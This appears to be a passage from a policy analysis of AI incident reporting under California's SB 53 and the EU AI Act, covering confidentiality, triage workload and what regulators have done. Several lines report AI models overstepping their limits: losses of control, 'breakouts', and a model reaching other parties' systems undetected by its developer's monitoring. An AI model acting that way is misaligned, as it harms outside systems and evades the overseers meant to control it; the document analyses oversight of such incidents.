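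Confidential filings create a security risk, because a collection of documents describing the most dangerous abilities of unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies. SB 53 and the AI Act both require officials to protect what they receive, but neither prescribes a particular system for doing so. One leak would make every developer's lawyers more cautious about the next filing. Strict secrecy also makes errors harder to catch, because the few people allowed to read a summary may not include anyone who can tell whether it is wrong.

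In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and her co-authors identify early choices that could shape California's system for years, including how much detail frameworks should contain and how officials should triage incident information. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

These goals conflict. Suppose California lowered its threshold and five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, roughly the number of losses of control that OpenAI has admitted. If an official took two days to examine each report, the 400 reports would take 800 working days, or nearly a year's full-time work for four people. If officials instead spent an hour on each report and two more days on each of the most serious tenth, they would need about 130 days, or just over half a year's work for one person.

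A workable first form could therefore have just two questions: did the model reach anyone else's systems, and did the developer's own monitoring catch it? For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had to answer yes to the first and no to the second. Agencies should review reports with that combination of answers first.

California's OES could publish an example framework and encourage companies to follow it, but requiring more detail in frameworks would take new legislation. The state therefore has less freedom on this point than the Carnegie report's advice might suggest.

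### What California will publish in 2027

OES's first anonymised annual report, due in 2027, will cover only incidents it has reviewed under SB 53. California has said that the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI safety incident of 2026, did not meet the threshold, so the report will probably leave it out.

The number of reports could still be informative. If OES received none in a year when three leading developers disclosed breakouts, legislators would have evidence that the definition is too narrow. If it received several, the public would learn that developers had found problems serious enough to qualify, though perhaps not much about them. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must also publish an annual summary of reports from protected employees. Comparing this summary with the OES count might show whether staff are raising concerns that their companies are not.

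### Decisions that turned on a report

No decision by OES or the AI Office is publicly known to have depended on a developer's required report, though confidentiality may hide some. For example, an official could have read a quarterly summary, called the company and obtained a change without anyone outside knowing.

The known actions started in other ways. Bonta opened his investigation after an attack that OpenAI had announced publicly, and the AI Office sent its copyright requests partly because documents were missing. The AI Office's safety requests come closest to acting on what an agency received. Officials read what two developers had given them and decided they needed more information, but so far this has led to further questions and not to a restriction on any model.

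The clearest case of a developer's information changing a release is still the limited launch of GPT-5.6. Federal officials requested the limited launch after a private briefing that no reporting law required.
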